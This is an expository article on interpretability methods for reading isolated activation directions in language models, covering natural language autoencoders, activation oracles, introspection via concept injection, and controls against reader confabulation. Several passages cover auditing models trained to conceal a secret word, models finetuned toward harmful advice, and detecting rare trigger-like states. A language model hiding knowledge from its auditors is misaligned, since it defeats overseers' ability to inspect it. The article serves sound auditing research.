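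Further training on differences nearly quadrupled the rate at which Qwen's NLA named the secret word, but it helped less with Gemma 3 12B. There the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the NLA still did not name any of the words it had never found before. The outcome also depended on the reward. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added a bonus of $\beta$ to the usual reconstruction reward whenever a description contained the target word. The results above are for $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, almost every description at nearly all positions came to include words about secrets and hints. These words were correct, since all of these models were concealing something, but they no longer depended on the vector.

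The study also tested three versions of Qwen finetuned to give harmful advice in one area. Such training can make a model misbehave more generally. A language model tried to identify the purpose of the finetuning from different kinds of evidence, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. The *activation difference lens* is the combination of Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering that produced the cat example at the beginning. An *activation oracle* is a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations.

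| Finetuned on | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions to the models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

The NLA was more useful than asking both models questions, but on average less useful than the other two methods. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found a likely reason in its descriptions. Nearly all of them began with a genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and only some mentioned the subject of the finetuning. The language model that read them took the recurring genre and format to be the main finding. These genre descriptions are fairly clearly a by-product of the unusual input. The NLA learned to describe genres because whole activations come from texts that have one, and it still did so when given differences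 from which most of the text's effect had been subtracted.

The activation difference lens has an advantage in this comparison because it uses steering as well as isolated readings. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which introduced the method, reports results for the token readings alone. Across 33 finetuned models, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens from Patchscopes were relevant to the finetuning, depending on the kind of model. The logit lens did less well. So a model that hasn't been trained to read activations can often produce relevant words from an activation difference alone.

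These percentages are somewhat generous because Minder and colleagues used the best of the first five positions for each model, chose the scale with the help of another language model, and gave the grader a description of the finetuning. The practical benefit was still large. An agent that received the token lists and steered examples, but couldn't query the models, scored at least 2 out of 5 for 82% of them. An agent that could query the models 50 times, but didn't have that information, reached that score for only 39%.

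The finetuned models were also unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues argue that because all the finetuning examples shared a topic, the model learned to represent that topic constantly, even on unrelated text. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text during finetuning, no agent averaged above 2. Broad finetuning, such as turning a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace. A difference is therefore easier to read in isolation when one strong concept dominates it, which is usually not the case after ordinary training.

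## How can a reading of the vector be told from the reader's own guess?

When no single concept dominates a vector, a verbalizer still describes it fluently. A language model produces text for any input, even a vector of random numbers, and it has its own knowledge to fill the gaps. Fluency is therefore weak evidence that a description is correct. It is more useful to know how much more often the reader gives the description for vectors that carry the concept than for vectors that don't:

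$$\frac{P(\text{description} \mid \text{vector carries the concept})}{P(\text{description} \mid \text{vector doesn't carry it})}$$

Suppose a reader mentions books for 80% of vectors about books and 40% of other vectors, and mentions snow for 20% of vectors about snow and 0.5% of others. The reader is then 2 times as likely to mention books when the vector is about books, and 40 times as likely to mention snow when the vector is about snow. A reading of "snow" is therefore much stronger evidence, even though the reader misses most vectors about snow. A study that reports only how often a reader is right omits how often it mentions the same topic for other vectors, which is needed to calculate this ratio.

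### Questions that the text alone can answer

If a reader can answer a question without the vector, a correct answer is not evidence about the vector. Li and colleagues studied *privileged* information, which we can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested whether a reader needs the vector to answer questions about simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. With Llama, the trained verbalizer did no better than a baseline given only the text. With Ministral, a model of the same size, the text-only baseline scored 68% and the verbalizer 61%. The verbalizer may still have used the activations, but we can't tell from these questions.

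To find out how a verbalizer could succeed without privileged information, they then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations at layer 15, and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the reconstruction used activations from every token, this method averaged 64%, the same as the verbalizer. A verbalizer could therefore be recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, which researchers call *text inversion*.

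A better test needs facts that the target model was trained on and the verbalizer wasn't. Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and finetuned the target model on their biographies. The trained verbalizer was apparently guessing from the names. It got the country right 72% of the time when the attributes fitted the names, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. With invented people and invented attributes, it scored zero on every question.

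They also reversed the test by training the verbalizer, but not the target model, on the invented facts. A verbalizer that described only information in the target model should have failed, yet this one answered 12–45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so the lowest scores could be luck, but the verbalizer clearly supplied some facts that weren't in the target model.

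The verbalizers may not be the only cause of the failures. In a version where both models had learned the invented facts, a linear probe on the target's activations was right only 18–38% of the time, so the facts may have been hard to find in those activations.

A reader can add facts of its own when it reads an isolated direction, too. It may also do something similar to text inversion. Lindsey's concept vectors come from the request "Tell me about {word}", so a reader that outputs the word may only be recovering it from the prompt. A simple way to test this would be to make the vector from texts that describe the concept without naming it.

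### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer arbitrary questions about activations. They used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activation. To insert a vector $v$, they add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token in layer 1:

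$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

As in an NLA, the reader therefore receives a small difference between two models at the same strength as a large one. The formula is also undefined for a zero vector, so a test without a vector has to skip this step.

The oracle did well for a method that needs no tuning for each task. On 20 models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen and colleagues also made their own version of the test with invented people, on which three open-weight models averaged about 5% before oracle training and 14% after it, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had never seen facts about these people, so some information must have come from the activations. Still, the oracles got most answers wrong. Karvonen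 and colleagues acknowledge these frequent errors and that the oracles are not trained to express uncertainty.

Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, adds in its project summary that oracles might be too expressive. If a model has noticed several things about a user but hasn't concluded that the user is Irish, an oracle could draw that conclusion itself and present it as the model's belief. A linear probe has less capacity to do this.

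Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the released oracles on reasoning by Qwen3 models. A language model rated 49.4% of the answers too vague or generic to be useful. Others were specific but wrong. For example, while the model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described the model as unsure how many fish were in a pond.

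Several of their tests used questions that the oracle couldn't answer from nearby text. Before the model gave the result of an arithmetic problem, they asked the oracle which number was coming. It kept answering "10" or "12", even when the result was 138 or −8,369. In another test, they gave the model puzzles with or without a necessary piece of information, and had it process exactly the same words in both cases. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. This test assumes that the activations at those words reflect the missing information. A probe could have checked this.

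Baselines without activations gave more mixed results. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, choosing cases where the preceding text didn't make this obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after they removed those that a language model could get from the text. A model given only the few words at that point got 0 of 181 right, so the oracle had some information beyond those words. But when they edited the earlier reasoning, all eight of the oracle's correct new answers repeated a keyword from just before the words they tested. In a multiple-choice version with 15 questions, the oracle scored 66% and the text-only model 47%, a difference of three questions.

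A further problem was that the oracle could answer from information it already had. Some Chinese models give false answers on politically sensitive topics, and Jakkli and colleagues used the oracle to look for the correct information in these models' activations. It did as well or better without the activations, since it was made from a Qwen model and already contained the facts.

In one of their positive results, the oracle did read a direction, although one added to ordinary activations. When they steered a model weakly with a "pirate" vector, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's text. A language model given the text did not detect the change.

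In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) think the negative results are partly due to how the oracles were scored. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which hides any information in the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On detecting whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, but its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.83. AUC is the chance that a true case gets a higher score than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scoring doesn't fully explain the earlier failure unless Jakkli and colleagues, who reported AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60, calculated them from the final answers rather than from the probabilities.

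Bauer and colleagues also improved the training data, partly by writing questions that are hard to answer from the preceding text. The new oracle was less vague and hallucinated less, but they say it still hallucinates frequently.

Their most practical suggestion is to sample ten answers for each item and keep the item only if at least eight agree. On secret words, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four-fifths of the items. The method also works for an isolated direction, since it requires only one vector. It removes guesses that vary from sample to sample, but not a guess that the reader always makes, as when an oracle answers "10" to every arithmetic problem.

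### Confabulation in natural language autoencoders

Text inversion cannot explain everything that verbalizers get right. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs, without further training, to twelve models with secret words. The NLAs' descriptions included the secret word at 14–27% of positions, although the models never output it. But a user who doesn't know the word would have to pick it out from many false statements.

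Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these false statements by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. A smaller Claude model split the descriptions into separate claims and checked each against the text. About 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details like quotations. False claims were usually still related to the text. For example, the NLA's description of a passage on Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

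Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred across nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this by comparing the description at the last token of a text with those at the nine tokens before it. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstructor did. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average, but the results were too noisy to help much with judging single claims. They note that these results concern claims about the text, and may not hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

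It is unclear whether more training makes confabulation worse. One group found a roughly constant rate, whereas Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that it grew. Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to rewarding the reconstruction of a single activation. Suppose one description fits activations at −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an expected squared error of 1, so the usual reward can't distinguish the two descriptions. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution of activations that fit a description, and limited the growth of false claims in three families of models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims,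 and found that NLAs initially improved at some auditing tasks but got worse with long training.

An NLA's verbalizer first learns from summaries that Claude writes, so its descriptions might repeat Claude's guesses. Researchers tested this in 2026 by corrupting the summaries for an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B. When every summary ended with the same sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions early in reinforcement learning, presumably because a sentence that never changes doesn't help reconstruct the activation.

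An NLA trained on deliberately false summaries ended up explaining 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% of a normal NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims to be true of the text. The normal NLA was also inaccurate, with its share of true claims falling from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. This was a small model with little training data, and the Opus NLA is much more accurate. But the experiment shows that an NLA can score well on reconstruction even when its descriptions are almost entirely false. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, which is especially important for reconstruction.

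An isolated direction has no source text to compare a claim with and no neighbouring tokens where the claim could recur, so neither of the practical checks on an NLA works for it. Sampling several descriptions of the same vector is only a partial substitute, because they all depend on the same input and the same reader. For a concept vector, a closer equivalent would be to split the prompts into separate groups, compute a vector from each, and see which claims recur.

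Trusting a reading's themes over its details also helps less with an isolated direction than with an ordinary activation. "Famous landmarks" is a fair summary of an activation from a text about San Francisco, but for an SAE feature that is active only on the Golden Gate Bridge, it leaves out what distinguishes the feature from its neighbours.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description picks out the right activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does. They imagine a two-part description. The first part names the apologetic words on which a state is active, such as "sorry", and the second interprets the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part alone may be enough for the reconstructor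 to find the activation. If so, deleting the second part does not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new wording moves the reconstructed vector.

They interpret the deletion experiment in the same way. Deleting a false but related claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. Both claims are false, so the difference fits a measure of closeness rather than a measure of truth.

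One could object that changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description produced a steering vector that changed Claude's behaviour as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word leads the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. The steering shows that this region affects the output, but not whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward some answer. The reply holds only as a point about the score, since the evidence in that case came from steering. It also suggests the test they propose, which is to edit the claim, reconstruct both versions, and steer with the difference. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim.

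The evidence needed to support a reading of an isolated direction depends largely on what the reading is for. A name for an SAE feature only has to identify it, so "cat" may be enough, but a claim that a direction makes the model hide its intentions needs evidence about what the direction does. An NLA's usual score doesn't support even a name, because it measures how well the NLA reconstructs whole activations.

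### Unexpected descriptions of steering vectors

A reader's surprising description of a vector may be right, because the researchers may have misnamed the vector. In a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers made an "evil" vector from contrasting responses, and steering with it made the model write evil responses. They then added a new word to the model and trained only that word's embedding until the model could use the word to produce text like its own steered responses. When prompted to define the word, the model described something closer to existential dread than to evil. It defined a word for the "sycophancy" vector as warmth and one for the "hallucination" vector as mysticism.

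The researchers checked this by prompting the model to be dreadful but not evil. Its responses went about as far along the "evil" vector as the steered ones, but a language model rated them only 19 out of 100 for evil on average, compared with 93 for the steered responses. So dread alone can produce a high value along this direction. The new word is an indirect reading of the vector, since the model learned it from steered text. Also, words learned from the original evil responses had the expected meaning. Still, we can't call a reading wrong just because it disagrees with the researchers' name for the vector.

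### Controls for an isolated direction

The following controls change one thing at a time and keep the prompt, the judge and the number of attempts the same.

1. Run the reader with no vector. Leave the placeholder in the prompt unchanged and ask the same question. This catches descriptions that come from the prompt or the reader's own knowledge, as with the censored facts. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the oracle tests, recommends making this a standard check.

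2. Read random directions. To match their covariance to real activations, draw $u = \Sigma^{1/2}\varepsilon$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\varepsilon$ contains independent standard normal numbers, then rescale $u$ to the length of $v$. This catches default answers and the reader's ability to find a meaning in noise. If $k$ out of $N$ random directions get the same reading, a cautious estimate of the chance of getting it by accident is $(k+1)/(N+1)$. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) averages three random directions to measure the effect of steering. For a reading, three would be too few, because the estimate could never fall below 25%.

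3. Shuffle the labels. For a concept vector, divide the prompts at random instead of by concept, and subtract the averages again. If the reading stays the same, it comes from the reader or from accidental differences between the prompts. For a large set of directions, also shuffle the finished descriptions and have the judge score the mismatched pairs. This catches descriptions vague enough to fit anything. If a judge accepts 50% of the real pairs and 30% of the mismatched ones, agreement is only $(0.5-0.3)/(1-0.3) \approx 29\%$ of the way from chance to perfect.

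4. Reverse the sign. A concept vector points from prompts without the concept to prompts with it, so the reversed vector should get a description of the prompts without it. If both get the same description, the reader has found the topic but not which way the vector points. The test is less fair for SAE features, which are never negative in use.

5. Try a range of scales. This catches readings that appear at only one strength. It can also create false successes if any match counts. If a random direction has a 2% chance of matching at each scale, and the scales are independent, the chance of at least one match in 32 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 48\%$. The random directions therefore need the same number of attempts. Li and colleagues suspected this problem in Patchscopes, which they counted as correct if any layer gave the right answer. With shuffled attributes it still got favourite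 sports right 24% of the time, compared with 8% for the trained verbalizer, which had one attempt.

6. Use a second reader with different training, preferably from a different model. This catches habits peculiar to the first reader. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) shows that such readers are possible, by training Qwen3-4B to recover text from Llama's activations. Two language models can share the same prejudices, however, so a simpler reader is a useful addition. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a newly trained linear probe. A probe needs many examples, so for an isolated direction we would have to train it on ordinary activations to detect the concept named in the reading, then check whether the direction raises its score.

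7. Predict the effect of steering. Write down what the reading implies before adding the direction to the model, and have someone who hasn't seen the reading judge the results. Steer with random directions at the same strength for comparison. This catches readings that reflect the reader's associations but not the direction's effect on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this comparison for the edit from "rewarded" to "penalized", which changed Claude's answers more effectively than a random vector did.

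The steering test is especially important because someone can optimize a vector to produce a chosen reading even if the vector barely changes the model's behaviour. A second reader might not produce that reading from the same vector, but only steering or a similar intervention tests the model itself.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well 24 concept families aligned with the model's output. This alignment predicted the largest effect of steering, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering with them had no effect. A reading of such a direction could be correct even though the prediction failed. How much steering a model tolerates also varies with the text, so the test needs more than one prompt.

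## How can a direction be read in a realistic context?

A direction $v$ on its own lacks the mean activation $\mu$ and the other features $r$ that accompany a concept in real text. We can restore some of this context before the reading by adding the mean, or restore more by using activations from texts that contain the concept naturally. More context makes the input more realistic, but it also gives the reader more to describe besides the direction.

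### Mixing with an average activation

The simplest fix is to add the mean activation back to the direction. In 2026 a researcher tried this on 45 SAE features from Qwen2.5-7B and called it "background washout". The researcher averaged last-token activations from 100 sentences in several languages, mixed this average with each feature's decoder direction, rescaled the result and gave it to an NLA's verbalizer.

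The setup also used a second model, Gemma 3 27B. A linear map carried each direction from Qwen's activation space into Gemma's, where Gemma's NLA described it. The score, called *lift*, measured how much more closely this description matched the Qwen NLA's description of the same feature than its descriptions of the other features. Lift was 0.163 without the background (95% interval 0.118 to 0.207) and 0.209 with it (0.161 to 0.257).

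These intervals overlap, and the difference of 0.046 would be only about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of readings were independent. Both sets used the same features, so comparing them feature by feature would be more precise, but the published results don't include that comparison. The score is also a weak standard, because a higher lift means more agreement with Qwen's NLA, which also read the directions in isolation.

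A more suggestive, though informal, observation from the same experiment is that adding the background usually brought the Gemma verbalizer's description of the final token closer to the feature's label. Without the background, the verbalizer often described that token as "e.g.", whatever the feature. The "e.g." looks like a by-product of the unusual input.

Mixing takes almost no extra work, since the same average can be used for every direction at a layer. However, it restores only $\mu$. A direction that modifies its context, such as one for sarcasm, has nothing in particular to modify in an average of 100 unrelated sentences. The average may also have content of its own, so we should read it alone too and discount whatever the reader outputs about it.

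### Reading with and without the direction

We can restore $r$ too by adding the direction to the activations of real texts. The reader describes each activation $h_i$ twice, with and without the direction, and we keep only what changes. For a claim $c$, such as "the text is about cats", the average change over $N$ texts is

$$\Delta_c(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[P(c \mid h_i + \alpha v) - P(c \mid h_i)\Bigr]$$

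where $\alpha$ is the strength and $P$ is how often the reader makes the claim. This is the direction's contribution in context, $g(h+v) - g(h)$, averaged over contexts. Habits of the reader that affect both descriptions equally, like an NLA's opening remarks about genre, cancel.

Suppose 3 of 50 text descriptions mention cats without the direction and 21 do with it, because 19 gain the mention and 1 loses it. If the direction had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and the chance of at most one loss in 20 changes would be $21/2^{20}$, or about 0.00002. Random variation between descriptions is therefore a very unlikely explanation. But any disturbance might make the reader mention cats, so a comparison with random directions is still necessary.

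As $\alpha$ grows, the sum points more and more along $v$ alone, so the isolated reading is the limiting case of this method. Adding a perpendicular direction at five times the activation's length already turns the activation by 79°. If we raise $\alpha$ gradually, we can see whether a reading appears while most of the context is still there or only once the context is almost gone.

When $v$ is added at low strength, the description can cover the context and leave out the direction. Blasi Núñez and colleagues noticed something similar in their differences between models. The token positions where an NLA named the secret word tended not to be the ones where it mentioned secrecy. They suggest that the descriptions are so short that a dominant concept can crowd out another. This also makes it hard to interpret a concept's disappearance from a description. If adding $v$ removes a mention of football,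 the direction may oppose football, or the description may have had no room to mention it.

*VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, builds its direction from text, using NLA descriptions before and after an edit like the one that replaced a rabbit with a mouse. We could use such edits to check a direction's proposed meaning. If a direction stands for cats, adding cats to the descriptions of many real activations should move the reconstructions roughly along that direction. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the reconstructor might represent the edit differently from how the model does.

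### Adding the direction while the model reads

So far, the reader has received the direction immediately after we add it. If we add it several layers earlier, the model's layers process it before the reader describes the result.

Bazzani and Mossing use this procedure to evaluate NLAs and call the result *steering sensitivity*. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 64 pairs of contrasting passages for each of 58 concepts, from which they calculated concept vectors for Qwen3-8B. They then ran Qwen on 48 random educational web documents and changed every activation at layer 12:

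$$h' = h + \alpha\, m\, \hat v$$

Here $m$ is the median length of an activation at that layer, $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is normally 1. The model then completed its computation, and the NLA described the resulting activations, usually at layer 24. The score is the share of descriptions that another language model judged to be noticeably about the concept.

The NLA named the concept more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18 than at layer 24, although it was trained only on layer 24. The later layers may have transformed the concept into something the NLA describes differently, or partly overwritten it. An NLA that received layers 8 to 35 together did better. Bazzani and Mossing don't find this surprising, since its input included the layer where they added the vector.

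To make NLAs more truthful, the researchers trained one for 50 more steps, rewarding claims that a judge could verify and penalising false ones. Its claims about texts became more accurate, but its steering sensitivity fell. This is probably because the added concept isn't in the document, so mentioning it looks like the inventions that the judge had penalised. The NLA that is most accurate on ordinary text may therefore be a poor choice for reading a direction that we add ourselves.

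Reading a whole document token by token takes a lot of compute, so Bazzani and Mossing also tried giving the NLA the average activation over a window of tokens. Whether this helps depends on how widely the information is spread. Averaging over $w$ tokens shrinks information present at only one of them to $1/w$ of its strength, but it preserves information present at all of them and averages out unrelated details. Secret words, which the NLA could read mainly at one position, became harder to find as the window grew. Signs that Qwen had made up a fact became easier to find as the window grew, until it was longer than the fabricated passage. Training the NLA on such averages also made it better at naming injected concepts from wide windows.

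Steering sensitivity has some gaps as evidence about an unknown direction. The score doesn't subtract how often the descriptions mention the concept without the vector, though such mentions should be rare for most concepts in random documents. The judge also knows which concept to look for. Bazzani and Mossing used only vectors known to work, leaving out the one for xylophones because it didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones. A perpendicular vector at $\alpha = 1$ also turns the activation by 45°, slightly more than the rotation at which GPT-2's output began to change in the plateau experiments. The result may differ at the strengths that occur in ordinary text.

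### Asking the model itself

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses *concept injection*, which adds a concept vector to a model's activations during a conversation in which the user asks whether the model notices an injected thought. The model under study is also the reader, so there is no separate reader with its own habits.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extends the experiment to 500 concepts in open-weight models and separates *detection* (reporting that something is there) from *identification* (naming the concept). At a moderate injection strength, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections and also named the concept in 4.6% of trials. It never reported an injection when there was none.

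A model's failure to report an injected direction is weak evidence against that direction's meaning, because refusal behavior partly explains these low rates. When the researchers removed the direction responsible for refusals, detection rose to 63.8%, and the model both detected the injection and named it correctly in 24.1% of trials, up from before. False alarms also rose, to 7.3%. The ability to detect injections also depends on training. Gemma without chat training reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

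A model's ability to detect a direction is little evidence of what the direction means. For pairs of easily detected concepts, researchers steered a model with the difference between the two vectors and then with its reverse. The model detected both in 23.3% of pairs. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliably identifying what. When the models guess wrong, they tend to name common, concrete things like apples, so a reading of "apple" is weaker evidence than a reading of a rarer word.

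A model can also name the injected concept correctly without recognizing an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out that adding a "bread" direction in a late layer can simply make the model write "bread". *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this by injecting the concept only during an earlier turn of the conversation and removing it before the question. The text is the same in every trial, so only traces in the stored activations can help the model choose among nine concepts. Across all 24 conditions, its answers carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the concept, while perfect answers would carry $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits.

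This is good evidence that the model can use some of a direction's content after we stop adding it. But choosing from a list is easier than naming a concept freely, and it can't reveal a meaning that isn't on the list. Training can improve free naming. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters learned to name injected concepts, including some that were not in its training data. Like other trained readers, though, such a model may give answers that reflect its training examples rather than the direction.

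The context can also keep a model from reporting a direction correctly. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injects concepts into models that process both images and text. With a real image in the prompt, the models often failed to report the injected concept or reported it as something visible in the picture. Replacing the image's activations with those of a plain gray image restored correct reports if the replacement began by layer 15. If it began later, the reports stayed suppressed, and the model often still described the concept as visible. A direction can thus affect what a model says even when the model reports it as part of the context. Comparing descriptions with and without the direction would reveal this effect, but asking the model directly about injected thoughts would not.

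### Texts that already contain the concept

If we can find texts in which the direction is naturally strong, we don't need to add anything. For an SAE feature, these are the texts that activate it most. Their activations are real, with the direction at the right strength and alongside features that actually occur with it.

The drawback is that concepts often found together become hard to separate, as with the conditional baseline in feature attribution. Meng and colleagues describe a feature that responds most strongly to the word "lively". The word appears in texts about debates, music and places, and Neuronpedia labels the feature "energetic social activities and atmospheres", which describes the word's contexts as much as the word itself. Meng and colleagues also cite research showing that labels based on activating texts can be too broad, miss a feature's effect on the output, or fit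 several features equally well.

We can reduce this problem by removing the direction. If a text's activation $h$ contains an amount $a$ of the direction $v$, we read both $h$ and $h - a\,v$. If the reading loses "lively" but keeps "music", the direction was responsible only for "lively". If it keeps both, other parts of the activation were enough for the reader to name the concept. Removal can also produce an activation that no text produces, so it works best alongside adding the direction elsewhere.

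Another solution is to compare texts that differ in only one concept. *Representation Without Control* (2026) does this for whether a gain or loss is final or exists only on paper. The researchers calculated a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 matched pairs of prompts about subjects like finance, reimbursement and casinos. They then kept the direction fixed and tested it on other pairs, including 40 written by a different language model, which helps show whether the direction depends on one writer's habits.

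A readout can be tested directly with matched pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ in one concept. Let $h_-$ and $h_+$ be the activations for the two versions. If $v$ stands for the concept, the reader should describe $h_- + v$ much as it describes $h_+$. Both the starting point and the target are real activations. The pairs are hard to write, since changing one concept often changes the tone, length or plausibility of the text. The same study left neutral outcomes out of its additional test set because the generated wording was ambiguous.

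How much the surrounding text matters depends on the layer. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) calculated directions from words without context and tested them on other words in sentences. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the direction separated the two classes of words with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.94 for words on their own. Across 12 models, the gap at the best layer was at most 0.04. In later layers, the directions from single words and from sentences diverged as the activations took in more context. A direction calculated from single words may therefore be adequate for an early layer, but a direction for a late layer should be calculated from full texts.

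### Keeping the input on the manifold

We can also use a second network to make the input more realistic, instead of choosing a context. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained such a network on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, taken from ordinary web text. The network is a *diffusion model*, the kind that image generators use, and it learns to turn random noise into activations that resemble its training data.

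To correct a steered activation $x$, they first scale every coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then mix in random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 small steps. A larger $t$ lets it change more of the activation. Luo and colleagues use $t = 0.5$.

They tested this on 500 SAE directions in Llama 8B. At the same level of fluency, steering with the correction made the model's text match the feature's description better than plain steering did. So steering with SAE features seems to fail partly because it pushes activations off the manifold. The correction also improved steering with vectors for personality traits. It helps most when the added vector is at least as long as a typical activation.

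The network's samples resemble real activations closely but not perfectly. Luo and colleagues measured the difference with the Fréchet distance, which compares means and covariances. For Llama 8B, the distance was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations and 6.91 for SAE reconstructions. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one GPU, and each model and layer needs its own run unless one network learns several layers.

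Luo and colleagues tested steering and not readouts, but the same correction could precede a reading. To see what it would do to a direction, suppose the activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ along that direction, after the scaling. A perfect diffusion model then keeps, apart from noise, this share of the activation's displacement from the mean:

$$k = \frac{(1-t)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2\sigma^2 + t^2}}$$

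| Standard deviation of real activations along the direction | Share kept at $t = 0.5$ | Share kept at $t = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 100% |
| 1 | 71% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 67% |

The correction shrinks a direction most when ordinary activations hardly vary along it. This helps when the direction is an artifact. But a state that a model enters on one text in a million also contributes very little variance, so the correction could erase a rare but real concept, such as a response to a secret trigger phrase. A real diffusion model isn't limited to bell curves, so it could learn the rare state as a separate region if its training data included enough examples.

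The diffusion model may also add meaning to an isolated direction, because it has to fill in everything else from what it has learned. The reader may then describe those invented details. Running the correction several times with different noise and keeping only what recurs would help. Luo and colleagues list information lost through noise as a limitation of the method and suggest also giving the network the original activation.

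Other methods follow a known curve instead of learning the whole distribution. In the number experiments of *The Shape of Beliefs*, steering the model's estimate of a distribution's mean along a straight line also makes its predictions much more spread out, while steering along the curve largely preserves the spread.

A reader of the straight direction might therefore correctly report "larger numbers" and also "more uncertainty", although the uncertainty comes from leaving the curve. Looking for a single direction may also be a mistake, because a classifier trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate the further the test values were from that range. For such concepts, we would have to read the difference between neighbouring points at several places on the curve. The evidence comes from numerical sequences, where researchers know the quantity and can vary it smoothly, which is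 possible for few concepts in ordinary text.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) needs less preparation than earlier methods, which required labelled averages and advance knowledge of whether the concept forms a line or a circle. It learns distances between activations from differences in the model's output probabilities for a small set of words for the concept. On four arithmetic tasks, it reliably led the model to the intended answer. But if two activations produce the same probabilities for those words, the method is designed to treat them as identical. A reading along its paths could therefore miss a difference that hasn't yet appeared in the model's output.

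Even a perfect manifold would not guarantee a correct reading, because an intervention can stay close to natural activations and still work through the wrong mechanism, as the planted pathways showed. Detectors based on distance also raise false alarms. In a small artificial network that Liu and Chen tested, detectors that caught 90% of the harmful changes also flagged at least 93% of the changes that had no effect on the output. Staying near the manifold removes one source of error, but we still have to test what the direction does.

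### A protocol for one direction

Suppose an isolated reading suggests that a direction represents cats. The following steps combine the methods that need fewer resources. The numbers in them are suggestions for a study of one direction with an NLA or a similar reader.

1. Write down the claim and its rivals. Here the rivals might be "pets" and "animals". Decide in advance what counts as a match, and have a judge score the descriptions without knowing which ones include the direction.

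2. Choose texts that played no part in making the direction. Take 60 at random and 40 on neighbouring subjects, such as dogs or visits to a vet. The neighbouring texts already suggest pets, so they help to separate the claim from its rivals. Also prepare 40 matched pairs that differ only in whether they concern cats.

3. Set the strengths from real text. Measure how much further the cat version of each pair extends along the direction than the other version. The average is the natural amount:

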